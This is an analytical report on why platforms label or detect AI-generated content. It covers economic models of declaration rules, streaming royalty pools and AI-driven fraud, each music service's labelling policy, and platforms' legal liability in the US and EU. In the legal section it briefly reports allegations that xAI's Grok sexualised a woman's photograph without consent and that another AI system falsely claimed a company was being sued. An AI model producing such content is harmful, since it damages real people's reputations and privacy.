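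As AI quality improves from 0.84 to 1.3, the best penalty rises from zero to 0.31. It stays there until quality reaches about 1.88, although some creators conceal their AI use from 1.3 onwards, and then drops to zero. Wu and colleagues describe this as a move from strict deterrence to partial screening to deregulation. By this logic, Instagram's December 2026 rule would suit a company that still expects AI content to lower engagement overall. That doesn't show Instagram reasoned this way, since regulators or advertisers could have pushed it in the same direction.

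### When declarations pay

Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring declarations pays only if AI quality and cost savings are both intermediate. With the numbers above, it pays when AI quality is between about 0.64 and about 1.36.

They explain the lower limit by saying that when AI quality is low, declarations discourage AI use without improving content enough to compensate, but their formulas don't support this. At a quality of 0.7, the platform earns more by requiring declarations than by using the detector alone. Below 0.64 no creator uses AI, so the platform earns 0.300 either way. Their proof puts the lower limit at the quality where creators begin to use AI. "Intermediate" therefore means AI is good enough for creators to use but not yet good enough for the platform to benefit.

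Cost savings matter for a similar reason. At a quality of 1.2, requiring declarations benefits the platform if AI cuts a creator's costs by about 28% to 91%. If AI saves very little, creators use it only where viewers like the result nearly as much as human work, or more, which suits the platform even without labels. If AI is nearly free, most creators keep using it even with a label, so labels mainly reduce engagement.

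Better detection can also lower the platform's profit. At a quality of 1.1, improving the detector from 60% to 90% accuracy would raise profit without declarations from 0.273 to 0.282. At a quality of 2, the same improvement would cut it from 0.420 to 0.373, because the platform would be labelling popular content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) cites a separate model by Jieteng Chen, Tony Ke and Jiwoong Shin in which the most accurate detector also isn't always best for the platform.

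This gives platforms a possible motive for failing to read signals they could read, but the mismatched software standards between companies would explain many of the same failures. A company could also have a poor detector because good ones are hard to build. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that state-of-the-art detectors are often less than 80% accurate.

Requiring declarations always lowers creators' total profit in this model. When AI quality is 1.1, profit falls 14%, from 0.311 to 0.266, a loss about four times the platform's gain. If AI is better than human work, the requirement also lowers the average quality of what people make, until AI becomes so good that every creator uses it under either rule. At 1.1, average quality falls while engagement rises, because viewers value labelled items below their actual quality.

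### Rewarding popular work instead of labelling

A platform can encourage human work without knowing who used AI. In Chaimanowong's model, creators either pay to make something that matches their own taste or get a random piece from an AI for free. The AI makes too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, so some viewers find little they like. The platform can't detect AI, but it can pay a bonus for any item that earns more than a certain amount. Niche work that AI underproduces is more likely to qualify, because it has fewer competitors.

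In a simulation with a poorly trained AI, every creator used it when the platform paid no bonus. A bonus raised the platform's revenue from 0.781 to 0.862, and its profit after paying the bonus from 0.781 to 0.806. Making the bonus easier to qualify for raised revenue further but lowered profit to 0.789. In a separate worked example with a better-trained AI, the platform did best by paying no bonus and letting everyone use AI.

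This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the platform has less reason to protect human work as AI improves, but the mechanisms in the two models differ. Viewers in Chaimanowong's model don't mind AI and only want content that suits their taste, so the platform has no reason to label anything.

### What Wu and colleagues leave out

Viewers in the model never suspect unlabelled content. This matters most at a quality of 2, where every item is AI-generated but viewers still treat the 40% that the detector misses as human work. If they realised that everything was AI-generated and discounted it all, the platform would earn 0.300 with or without declarations. The advantage of leaving good AI content unlabelled therefore depends on viewers not being suspicious when a label is missing. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many people aren't, but some viewers already suspect genuine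 photographs of being fake.

The assumed dislike of AI is also very strong. With *f* spread evenly from 0 to 1, a label halves an item's value on average, whereas disclosure on TikTok reduced likes by 7 to 8%. If every creator lost 7%, requiring declarations would pay only at qualities between about 0.67 and 0.69. At other qualities, the labels would be too weak to make anyone return to working by hand. The effect on TikTok may vary widely between creators, and likes are only part of what an audience values, but labelling probably pays in fewer cases than the worked example suggests.

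Many platforms also sell or promote their own AI tools. Indicator points out in its guide to AI labels that Google and Meta both develop generative AI and run platforms, and that OpenAI now does too. In the model, the platform earns only commission. At a quality of 1.1, requiring declarations stops 28% of creators from using AI. If creators bought their AI from the platform, and it made a profit of more than about 0.04 on each item (only about 15% of what a creator spends on making an AI item), the lost profit on AI sales would outweigh the gain from labelling.

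In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), the platform also sells AI-generated content alongside its creators' work and sets the prices of both. A company in that position would be labelling its own product. Chaimanowong notes that it may still have reasons to limit AI use, citing a model by Yuan and colleagues in which a platform should charge for AI tools because otherwise so many low-quality creators would adopt them that the better creators would leave.

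In Wu and colleagues' model, neither creators nor viewers can leave the platform. In reality, creators who lost 14% of their profit might post on a rival platform that didn't require them to declare AI-generated content. A platform might then want declarations only if its competitors required them too. But viewers tired of AI content might move to the platform with better labels.

Subscriptions also change the incentive to label. The model treats income as proportional to engagement, but a subscription service loses money mainly when customers cancel. In *AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation*, Wu, Hu and Chen (2024) modelled platforms that skilled creators can leave. They found that watermarking AI content kept more of these creators when the cost of human work was moderate, which improved content quality and subscriber satisfaction.

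The platform in the worked example also faces no penalty for ignoring the law. At a quality of 2, requiring declarations lowers its profit by 0.028, or about 7%, so an expected fine above that amount would change its decision. The model also leaves out the cost of labelling mistakes, because it assumes that creators whose human work is flagged can always clear it through a free appeal.

Creators in the model don't compete with each other for attention either. Each makes one item, and its earnings don't depend on what others post. So nobody in the model gains when other people's AI content gets a label, which largely explains why declarations always reduce creators' total profit there. Where creators compete for the same viewers or money, a label that puts people off one item can help other creators, and those who work by hand may want labels more than the platform does.

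## How do royalties shape what music services disclose?

Most streaming services set aside part of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it among rights holders by their share of streams, so musicians on a service compete for the same money. Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music all pay in this "pro rata" way, according to *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content* (2026), a comparison by the entertainment data company Luminate. A stream of an AI-generated track therefore earns as much as any other stream.

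Suppose a service earns €100 million in a month and puts €70 million into the royalty pool. Its customers stream 20 billion tracks that month, so each stream is worth €0.0035, and a musician with a million streams gets €3,500 before a record company or distributor takes its cut. If AI-generated tracks account for 3% of streams, the people who uploaded them collect €2.1 million.

Much of that listening may be fraudulent. Deezer, a French streaming service, reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3% of its streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. When Deezer detects fraudulent streams, it excludes them from the royalty calculation. In the example, excluding 85% of the AI streams would cut their share from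 3% of all streams to about 0.46% of the remaining streams, worth €0.32 million.

| | AI-generated tracks get | Other tracks get | A musician with a million streams gets | The service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | €0 | €70m | €3,608 | €30m |
| AI tracks have 3% of streams | €2.1m | €67.9m | €3,500 | €30m |
| The service removes 85% of those AI streams as fraud | €0.32m | €69.68m | €3,592 | €30m |

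If people would play the other tracks as often as before, as the first row assumes, AI tracks cost the musician €108 a month, and removing the fraud gives back €92 of it. A record company whose artists have 30% of all streams would gain about €550,000 a month from removing the fraud. The service keeps €30 million in every row.

### Does AI music save a service money?

Under a fixed revenue share, AI music costs a streaming service the same as any other music, even though it is cheap to make. This contradicts the common suspicion that services welcome AI music because it is cheap. If AI tracks took half of all streams, the example service would still pay out €70 million, and half of that would go to the people who uploaded the AI tracks.

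Some licences are more complicated because they guarantee large record companies a minimum payment. A track from an independent uploader without such a guarantee may therefore cost a service slightly less, whether the uploader played the music or made it with an AI song generator.

A service does save money if it owns the music, commissions it for a flat fee or licenses it at a lower rate. Suppose the example service pays musicians €200,000 for a set of background tracks, keeps the rights, and puts the tracks in its own playlists until they reach 3% of streams. The tracks' share of the pool is €2.1 million, which the service keeps. After the fee, it is €1.9 million better off, and every other rights holder is worse off, as in the second row of the table.

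Making those tracks with AI would save at most another €200,000. Nearly all the benefit comes from owning the music, so the suspicion about AI is really about ownership and licence terms, which an AI label would not reveal.

*The Ghosts in the Machine* (2025), a *Harper's Magazine* article drawn from the journalist Liz Pelly's book *Mood Machine*, describes a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied background music on terms that gave Spotify a better margin. Pelly reported that by 2023 more than 150 Spotify playlists, mostly for moods and activities such as sleep or dinner, consisted almost entirely of this music. Musicians described being paid a flat fee for tracks that appeared under invented names.

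Spotify told Pelly that it did not encourage staff to add the music to playlists. In 2017, it had answered stories about "fake artists" by saying that it owned no rights and was not a record company. In its September 2025 AI policy, Spotify again said that it "does not create or own music" and that it treats all music equally, whatever tools the artist used. Spotify has also denied adding AI songs to playlists to avoid payments, according to *Spotify Rolls Out AI Disclosure Rules and Impersonation Protections*.

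These denials and Pelly's account can mostly both be true. A company can own no music and still license some of it more cheaply, and the promise "equally, whatever the tools" is about AI, not rates. But Pelly reported on music by human musicians, and there is no good evidence that Spotify has a similar arrangement for AI-generated tracks. If it did, the AI Persona badge would probably not appear on them, since background music is rarely presented with a photorealistic face.

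### Why fraud and AI go together

Fraudsters can use software to play any song, whether human-made or AI-generated, but AI gives them many songs to spread the plays across. 100 million plays would look suspicious on a single unknown track but may not when divided among 100,000 tracks with 1,000 plays each.

In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, over a streaming scheme. Smith allegedly planned for 1,040 accounts to play about 636 songs a day each, or 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that would bring in about $1.2 million a year in royalties. Prosecutors said the scheme spread its plays over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

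On the example service, one such account would play about 19,000 tracks a month and take about €67 from the pool, for a subscription of perhaps €10. The profit comes from other subscribers' money. Luminate mentions proposals for "user-based" payment, in which each customer's money goes only to the artists that customer plays. A €10 account could then take back at most the €7 its subscription added to the pool, so the fraud would lose money. Luminate says this change would need wide agreement in the industry.

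Labelling a track or leaving it out of recommendations does nothing to stop this kind of fraud, because the software plays whatever its owner chose. Deezer gives fraud as a reason for both measures, but it protects the royalty pool by separately finding manipulated streams and not paying for them. Knowing which tracks are AI-generated may still help Deezer decide where to look for fraud.

Even if 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, most of the fraud on Deezer used other music. Deezer says that 8% of all its streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 3% of streams, their fraudulent streams made up about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the total fraud. If they had only 1% of streams, the proportion would be nearer a tenth.

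### Half of the uploads, hardly any of the listening

Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day when it began scanning uploads in January 2025. By September 2025 it was receiving 30,000 a day, or 28% of daily deliveries, according to Music Week's *Spotify cleans up AI slop with more protections for real artists*. The number had reached 75,000, or 44%, by April 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*. In June it was about 90,000, and AI tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days.

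Apple has described the same imbalance. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the music the service receives each month is "100% AI" but accounts for less than 0.5% of usage, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*.

Deezer says listening is so low because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. That may be part of the reason, but Apple had announced no such exclusion and its figure is lower. The two companies may also be counting differently. Deezer's wording suggests that its 1 to 3% includes fraudulent plays. If it does, and 85% of all the plays it counts were fraudulent, genuine listening is between 0.15% and 0.45%, which is close to Apple's figure. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone hears most new uploads, whether people or AI made them.

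The clearest direct cost of AI music to a service is storing and processing tracks that nobody plays. Deezer has stopped keeping high-resolution versions of AI tracks. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks that uploaders use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. A service can reduce this cost by deleting tracks, without labelling them.

### The Velvet Sundown

In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify with pictures of four musicians who did not exist. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper on AI and cultural work, reports that the band had nearly a million listeners within a few weeks, while a human artist often needs six months to a year to see any results. The band's songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist of suggestions, and in user-made playlists with hundreds of thousands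 of followers, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*.

The project's creator eventually disclosed the use of AI. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* notes that Spotify's rules did not require this. Deezer's detector had already flagged the same music as AI-generated, so listeners could learn from Deezer what Spotify had not told them. That September, Music Week reported that the band's Spotify following had since declined.

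The Velvet Sundown's streams would not have saved Spotify money, although the episode is often told that way, because each million would have cost it the same as a million streams of anyone else. At the example's rate, each million would have moved about €3,500 from other rights holders to the band. Spotify risked losing listeners' confidence in its recommendations. When it announced the AI Persona badge a year later, it said listeners had told it they dislike finding out that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated. Under the new rules, the band would probably get a badge and be excluded from recommendations because its four musicians are invented, but it would still collect royalties.

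### What listeners can now see

Deezer started tagging AI-generated music in June 2025, before any other streaming service. One sentence in its July 2026 press release gives the date as June 2026, but the release's notes and a later announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), give 2025. Deezer tags whole albums and had tagged more than 14 million by October 2026. Before the end of 2026, it also plans to add a switch that removes fully AI-generated music from a user's search results.

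AI Credits, one of Spotify's three separate notices, were introduced in 2026. They show that AI generated part of a track, such as the lyrics or the vocals, but never label the track as a whole. They are still a test feature and depend on the uploader's distributor taking part. They appear only on phones, in the song credits and on the screen for the track that is playing. Spotify told Music Business Worldwide, in *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, that a song without AI credits may still have been made using AI.

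The second notice, the "Verified by Spotify" checkmark, certifies people. *Spotify's new badge aims to separate human artists from AI-generated personas* (Das, 2026) reports that Spotify announced it on 30 April 2026. Musicians who use AI as a tool can have one if they present themselves honestly, so the checkmark proves that an artist exists but not that the artist played the music. Spotify says that verified profiles make up more than 99% of the artists its users actively search for. But the Velvet Sundown reached people through Spotify's software and other people's playlists, not through searches.

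The third notice is the AI Persona badge, which Spotify had put on thousands of profiles by October, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Tapping the badge shows whether the artist declared the persona or Spotify's reviewers assigned the label.

Apple Music introduced "Transparency Tags" in March 2026 so that record companies and distributors could declare AI use. In August it told them that the tags would become compulsory wherever AI made "a material portion" of the content, and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. It did not state a penalty for leaving a tag off, and it did not define "material" except for tracks that come mainly from a generative AI service.

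In October 2026, YouTube Music added an "AI" label for songs made primarily with generative AI, such as those in which a model produced both the composition and the vocals. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube uses its own detection tools and is working with music companies to improve them.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What listeners see | What happens to the music |
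|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Detector | Album tag, since June 2025 | Left out of recommendations; deleted if unplayed for six months or used for fraud |
| Spotify | Declarations; reviewers for personas | Optional credits; AI Persona badge since September 2026 | Personas left out of recommendations by default; normal royalties |
| Apple Music | Declarations, compulsory under an August 2026 rule | "Made With AI" label, promised for late 2026 | No change announced |
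| YouTube Music | Detector | "AI" label, since October 2026 | Normal royalties |
| Tidal | Detector | Tag, announced June 2026 | No royalties for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Qobuz | Detector | Tag on AI music | Left out of recommendations, or refused (reports differ) |
| Bandcamp | Not reported | Nothing to label | Refuses fully AI-generated music |

Reports differ on how Qobuz, a French music service, treats AI music. Luminate wrote in June 2026 that Qobuz tags it and leaves it out of recommendations, while The Next Web wrote in August that Qobuz refuses it. Qobuz may have tightened its policy in between, or one of the reports may be wrong. Beatport, a download shop for DJs, also said in August that it would refuse fully AI-generated tracks and tag AI-assisted ones.

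Bandcamp has one of the strictest policies on AI music, even though it has no shared royalty pool. It sells music directly and takes a cut of each sale, so an AI album doesn't reduce what other artists are paid for their sales. Its customers often buy an album to support the person who made it, which seems a more likely reason for the ban than payments.

### The label that was not compulsory

Several reports in mid-2026 said that Spotify had made AI labels compulsory for all tracks. Brandspur's *Spotify Rolls Out Mandatory AI Music Labels And Tougher Anti-Spam Measures* (2026), published in June, said that creators and distributors would have to disclose AI use and that Spotify might downgrade or remove tracks that didn't comply. It cited no statement from Spotify.

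Spotify's own instructions make AI disclosure optional, contrary to reports that it is required. Its help page for artists calls AI credits "optional", and its page for distributors says disclosure is "currently optional" and that nobody has to update older music. Luminate, which contacted the services to check its comparison, also described the disclosures as voluntary that June, and Stereogum still described them as a choice in October. Apple had said in March that its own tags would eventually be required, so some of the reports may have confused the two companies.

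Spotify's figures have caused similar confusion. In September 2025 it said that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. That count included duplicates, very short tracks and other spam that doesn't require AI. In October 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gave the same number but described the removals as AI-generated songs and spam. This may be the old count repeated, and nobody outside Spotify can say how many of the tracks were AI-generated. Spotify's newer figure from that month, 50 million "slop and spam" tracks left out of recommendations, also includes more than AI music.

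Deezer's statistics also deserve some caution, because Deezer has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026 and gains if AI music looks like a serious problem. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. It also reports that, of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. These are different groups, and people who switch to the service best known for tagging AI music may not be typical. Even so, the results suggest that many users of other services have saved AI tracks without knowing it.

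### Detecting without telling

Technical difficulty doesn't explain these differences very well. Deezer and YouTube show listeners what their detectors find. Apple has a detector that, according to Schusser, can identify which AI model produced a track, yet it asks record companies to declare AI use. Schusser's reason was that every record company is delivering AI music, perhaps without knowing it, and needs to develop its own tools.

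Spotify also uses detection. In an October 2026 statement quoted by Stereogum, it said it combines several outside AI detection tools with listening and upload patterns and other signals to find slop and spam. It warned that detection "has limitations" and will get harder as AI improves. Over six months, Spotify changed its recommendation system several times to favour human artists, according to McNeal. Spotify therefore acts on evidence that a track may be AI-generated but doesn't show listeners that evidence.

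As with Meta and the photographers, there is a fair reason for this, since a wrong label is public, while a track wrongly left out of some recommendations loses only a few plays. Spotify also argues that services should not have to sort every song into "AI" or "not AI". Still, the musician may never learn why the track lost plays, and listeners are told nothing. Spotify could tell the musician privately, as it already does with AI Personas, without labelling the song.

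### What declaring AI costs an uploader

A service's payment rules affect whether it can trust what uploaders tell it. This is clearest at Tidal, which pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, describes this as the most aggressive financial policy. An uploader who disclosed such a track would lose all its royalties, so Tidal has to rely on a detector.

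Ending royalties for AI tracks would also bring other musicians little extra income. In the €70 million example, ending royalties for all AI tracks once the fraud had been eliminated would raise the income of a musician with a million streams from €3,592 to €3,608. A service would have to weigh that €16 against the chance of wrongly cutting off a human musician's entire income.

Spotify, by contrast, still lets people earn money from tracks they made with outside AI tools (Tubefilter, 2026), and it promised in 2025 not to rank tracks lower because of what their makers disclosed. An artist who discloses AI vocals therefore risks only a bad reaction from listeners, but gets no reward for disclosing them. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day. One song can carry several, for lyrics, vocals and production, and Deezer alone receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks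 a day, so the credits probably cover only part of the AI music that Spotify receives.

Most of these declarations pass through distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs to streaming services. Some distributors charge uploaders an annual fee whether or not anyone listens, so they earn money from a person who uploads thousands of AI tracks, while Deezer pays to store those tracks. Distributors' rules vary widely. According to Luminate, CD Baby refuses music that is even partly AI-generated, while DistroKid accepts AI music as long as the uploader owns all the rights.

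DistroKid was also the first distributor to offer Spotify's AI Credits, according to Industry Folks' *Spotify Adds AI Tags in Song Credits*. By October 2026, the record companies Universal and Sony had sued DistroKid to find out how much AI music it handles, according to a headline on the trade site Hypebot.

### Record companies on both sides

Record companies have the most to gain from AI labels on other people's music, because that music draws on the same royalty pool as theirs. Universal and Warner welcomed Spotify's 2025 policy, and Universal complained in its statement of a "sea of noise" that drowns out artists. But their own artists also use AI, and a label that put those artists' music in the same category as a song generator's output would hurt them.

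The scheme the industry proposed in July 2026 addresses this with two labels. ARIA (2026), the Australian record industry's association, explains that "AI-Generated" applies when AI produced the whole recording or its main creative elements, such as the lead vocal. "AI-Assisted" applies when people performed the lead vocal and main instruments and AI supplied some other parts. The labels do not cover lyrics, composition, videos or cover art.

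Suppose a chatbot writes a song's words and melody, and a well-known singer records it with a band. The recording gets no label under the industry's scheme. Spotify would show an AI credit for the lyrics if the singer's company chose to declare it, and Apple Music would require the company to tag the composition. The industry's scheme may cover only recordings because the organisations behind it mostly represent recordings, but it leaves unlabelled the kind of AI use that an established artist can hide most easily.

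Record companies have also begun to earn money from AI music. The three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner with Suno a month later, and both settlements included licences for new products. A licensed generator pays the record company to use its catalogue, while an unlicensed one competes with that catalogue without paying.

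The distributor TuneCore already refuses tracks from AI services whose models were trained on unlicensed music. The industry's two AI labels don't make that distinction, so songs from licensed and unlicensed generators would carry the same "AI-Generated" label. As record companies earn more from licensing, they may become less keen on a label that puts listeners off both kinds of song.

Spotify is moving in the same direction. It has agreements with Sony, Universal, Warner and the independent music companies Merlin and Believe to develop what it calls responsible AI products. In August 2026, Tubefilter reported that Spotify, unlike some other platforms, still had no tool for users to generate content that others could hear. By 20 October, Hypebot had reported that artists with Believe and TuneCore could opt in to an AI remix tool from Spotify.

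The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether remixes would draw on the ordinary royalty pool or bring in separate income that Spotify shares with the record companies. If listeners paid extra for the tool, Spotify would earn extra money from AI music, which it doesn't from the Velvet Sundown. Spotify and the record companies that licensed the songs would then have a commercial reason to keep an AI label from looking like a warning.

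## What legal and practical risks does labelling carry for a platform?

Some platforms detect AI content without telling users, possibly for legal reasons. A company that labels the content might become responsible for it, either because the label is the company's own statement or because it shows what the company knew. Responsibility depends mostly on who made the statement under US law, and on what the company knew or controlled under EU law.

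### Whose statement is a label?

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory deepfake, the victim can usually sue the user but not the platform. Holmes points out in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, that platforms remain responsible for information they develop themselves. That probably includes a "Made with AI" notice, since the platform wrote it. Above the Law's *Section 230 Continues To Not Mean Whatever You Want It To* (2021) makes the same argument about warnings Facebook attached to posts.

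But labelling a post does not make the platform responsible for the post itself. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, says courts should apply Section 230 separately to each claim and each piece of information. He cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which an appeals court allowed claims about errors that a company allegedly introduced while processing public records. By the same logic, a platform could be sued over a wrong label while Section 230 still protected it from claims about the post itself.

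Courts don't always hold a platform liable for words it adds to a post. In *Eizenga v. MediaLab* (May 2026), the website WorldStarHipHop had reposted a video that allegedly misrepresented a man as a violent boyfriend. It added "CYCLE OF ABUSE" to the caption and tagged the video "domestic violence". The court found these changes too minor to remove Section 230 protection. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *WorldStarHipHop Gets Section 230 Dismissal*, doubts that all courts would agree.

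A 2025 case had the opposite result. A Missouri state senator had reposted a false claim about a man and added a demand to close the border. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the senator's own post and let the lawsuit continue. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, agrees that Section 230 did not protect the added words but thinks the legal claim should still have failed, because those words contained nothing false about the man.

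Someone who sues over a label must show that it is false and harmful. The television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook for defamation after it labelled one of his videos "Partly False". Legal Newsline reports that the judge dismissed the case, ruling that calling the process a fact-check did not make the label a statement of objective fact.

"Made with AI" is a riskier label than "Partly False" because whether a camera took a photograph is a matter of fact. A news photographer could argue that the label implies that they faked a picture. "AI info" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer it, although Gong and colleagues found that ambiguous labels make people more inclined to avoid the content.

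A label that only repeats the uploader's own declaration is safer still, because the information came from somebody else and the platform has a good argument that Section 230 covers it. This may be one reason platforms rely so heavily on declarations, although declarations are also much cheaper than detectors.

### Does knowing that AI made something count as knowing that it is illegal?

In the EU, the Digital Services Act exempts a company from liability for content it hosts if it does not actually know that the content is illegal. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) explain in *The hosting defence* that, for damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of illegal content keeps the exemption if it acts quickly to remove or block it.

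Making a video with AI is not illegal in itself, so a platform that detects AI has usually learned nothing about whether the video is legal. A missing disclosure probably doesn't change this. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that breaking the EU AI Act's disclosure rules is unlikely to oblige platforms to remove the content.

Impersonation is a harder case. Suppose a well-known doctor appears in an advertisement for a pill. A platform could reasonably believe the doctor had filmed it. If its detector shows that AI made the video, and the account doesn't belong to the doctor, the platform has good reason to suspect fraud. It would then have to review the advertisement and perhaps remove it, or risk losing its exemption from liability if the victim sued for damages.

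The platform gains this knowledge when it detects the AI, whether or not it then adds a label. Spotify uses detection tools without showing listeners the results, so it may know as much about a track as Deezer, which shows them. Not labelling the track might make the knowledge harder to prove, but the platform still has it. The legal argument is therefore a reason not to look for AI content, but only a weak reason not to label what the platform has already found.

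The EU tried to remove hosts' incentive not to look for illegal content with Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, which addresses what the guide *Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance* calls the "Good Samaritan" problem. Under this article, hosts do not lose their liability exemption solely because they voluntarily look for such content or take steps that EU or national law requires.

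AI detection doesn't fit this wording neatly, because most AI content is legal. A very large online platform could argue that it looks for deepfakes to meet its duties under the same Act. Deezer would find that argument harder to make about ordinary AI-generated songs. The word "solely" also limits the protection. A court can't remove the exemption just because a platform searched, but a platform that finds something illegal must still act on it.

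### Losing the exemption by controlling content

Two rulings in 2026 by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the exemption. One concerned Coyote, a driving app that shares users' reports of roadside police checks with other drivers. The CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), a press release about the June ruling, explains that a company controls content if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order the content appears. Such a company cannot use the exemption, even if nobody there knows what the content is.

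Conventus Law concludes that the ruling largely removes the exemption for platforms that rank content. De Bandt, a Belgian law firm, reads the ruling more narrowly in *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*. In the firm's view, a platform keeps the exemption if it only categorises and indexes content to make it easier to find, but loses it if its algorithm decides what to distribute in the company's own interest.

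A platform that already ranks every post gains little legal protection by avoiding AI labels or recommendation exclusion, although a label looks like categorisation and exclusion looks more like control. If Conventus Law is right, the platform has already lost the exemption by ranking posts, and if De Bandt is right, adding a label alone probably won't forfeit it.

The July ruling concerned Google, which Italy's communications regulator had fined €750,000 over YouTube videos promoting gambling. The regulator also ordered Google to remove 630 videos, according to the judgment reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026). Before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, Google had reviewed the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions. The CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) explains that such a review gives a company specific knowledge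 of a channel's essential content. The Italian court must still decide whether Google could reasonably have been unaware of the gambling promotion.

Cowper-Coles and Mountain think the ruling applies to automated reviews as well as manual ones. Spotify's reviewers, who examine profiles to decide whether an artist exists, could therefore gain similar knowledge. If a profile imitated a real singer, Spotify would find it hard to claim it hadn't noticed.

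A company that loses the exemption is liable only if it has also broken a law. Italy fined Google because Italian law bans gambling advertisements and holds the owners of sites that carry them responsible.

The hosting exemption does not apply to breaches of data protection law. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), a woman sued a Romanian online marketplace over a false advertisement about her. EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that the CJEU treated the advertisement's implied claims about her sex life as sensitive personal data, whether or not they were true. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) concludes that the ruling pushes platforms to prevent such breaches instead of waiting for complaints.

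A sexual deepfake of a real person could raise the same issue, so platforms have a reason to look for such content. But Mondaq notes that active checks may lead a court to doubt that a platform is neutral enough to keep the exemption for other kinds of illegal content.

### The legal risks of saying nothing

Copyright law gives platforms little reason to avoid labelling. Section 230 does not cover federal copyright claims, but another US law protects hosts that remove infringing material when they learn of it. A detector may show that a song is AI-generated without showing whose song, if anyone's, the generator copied. Claims about imitating a singer's voice often rely on state law. Goldman notes that courts in the western US apply Section 230 to state intellectual property claims, but that many other courts don't.

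A platform can be sued for not disclosing AI content. Universal has sued the distributor DistroKid for copyright infringement and deceptive trade practices, alleging that it presented releases as authentic artists' work while letting people flood streaming services with undisclosed AI tracks (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). By most estimates, DistroKid delivers 30 to 40% of new music on those services, so a ruling against it could affect much of the market. The argument may be weaker against a streaming service than against a distributor, which vouches for what it delivers.

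The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that mislead consumers. Villanueva explains that it can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. In the experiments, pop listeners offered less money for a song once they knew AI had made it, which suggests that this information can matter. A regulator would still have to show that saying nothing misled people, which would be easier for a profile with pictures of invented musicians than for an unlabelled song.

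Labelling can expose a platform to deception claims. In 2025 the FTC took action against the seller of an AI detector, alleging that it lacked evidence for the accuracy it advertised. A platform that promised to label all AI content and missed much of it could face a similar complaint. But the FTC has set aside a 2024 order concerning an AI tool on the grounds that the order burdened innovation, so it may not be eager to bring such cases.

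### When the platform made the content itself

Section 230 protects platforms from claims about information that someone else provided. A platform that runs its own AI generator may be partly responsible for creating what users make with it, and so may lose that protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* advises platforms to keep their curation of users' posts separate from their own content creation.

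In January 2026, a woman brought a class action against xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had changed a photograph of her fully clothed into an image of her in a revealing bikini, according to the ABA Journal. The complaint also alleged that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days, and that 41 to 65% of them contained sexualised content. Her claims include defamation, on the theory, as Quinn Emanuel explains it, that the images gave the false impression that the women had really been photographed that way.

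A clear AI label would weaken that part of the case, since viewers would know the image was not a real photograph, but it would not address the complaint that Grok sexualised her image without her consent.

Text generators have led to similar lawsuits. Haynes Boone describes a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, that says it lost customers after an AI system generated a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it.

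A platform therefore has the strongest legal reason to label content from its own generator. It is also least likely to mislabel that content, because it knows where the content came from.

### The photographers and "Made with AI"

In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on content across its platforms. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a photograph he had taken on film at a basketball game 40 years earlier. He guessed that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered it, according to APH Networks' *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, which quotes The Verge. Souza told TechCrunch that Instagram had practically forced him to use the label.

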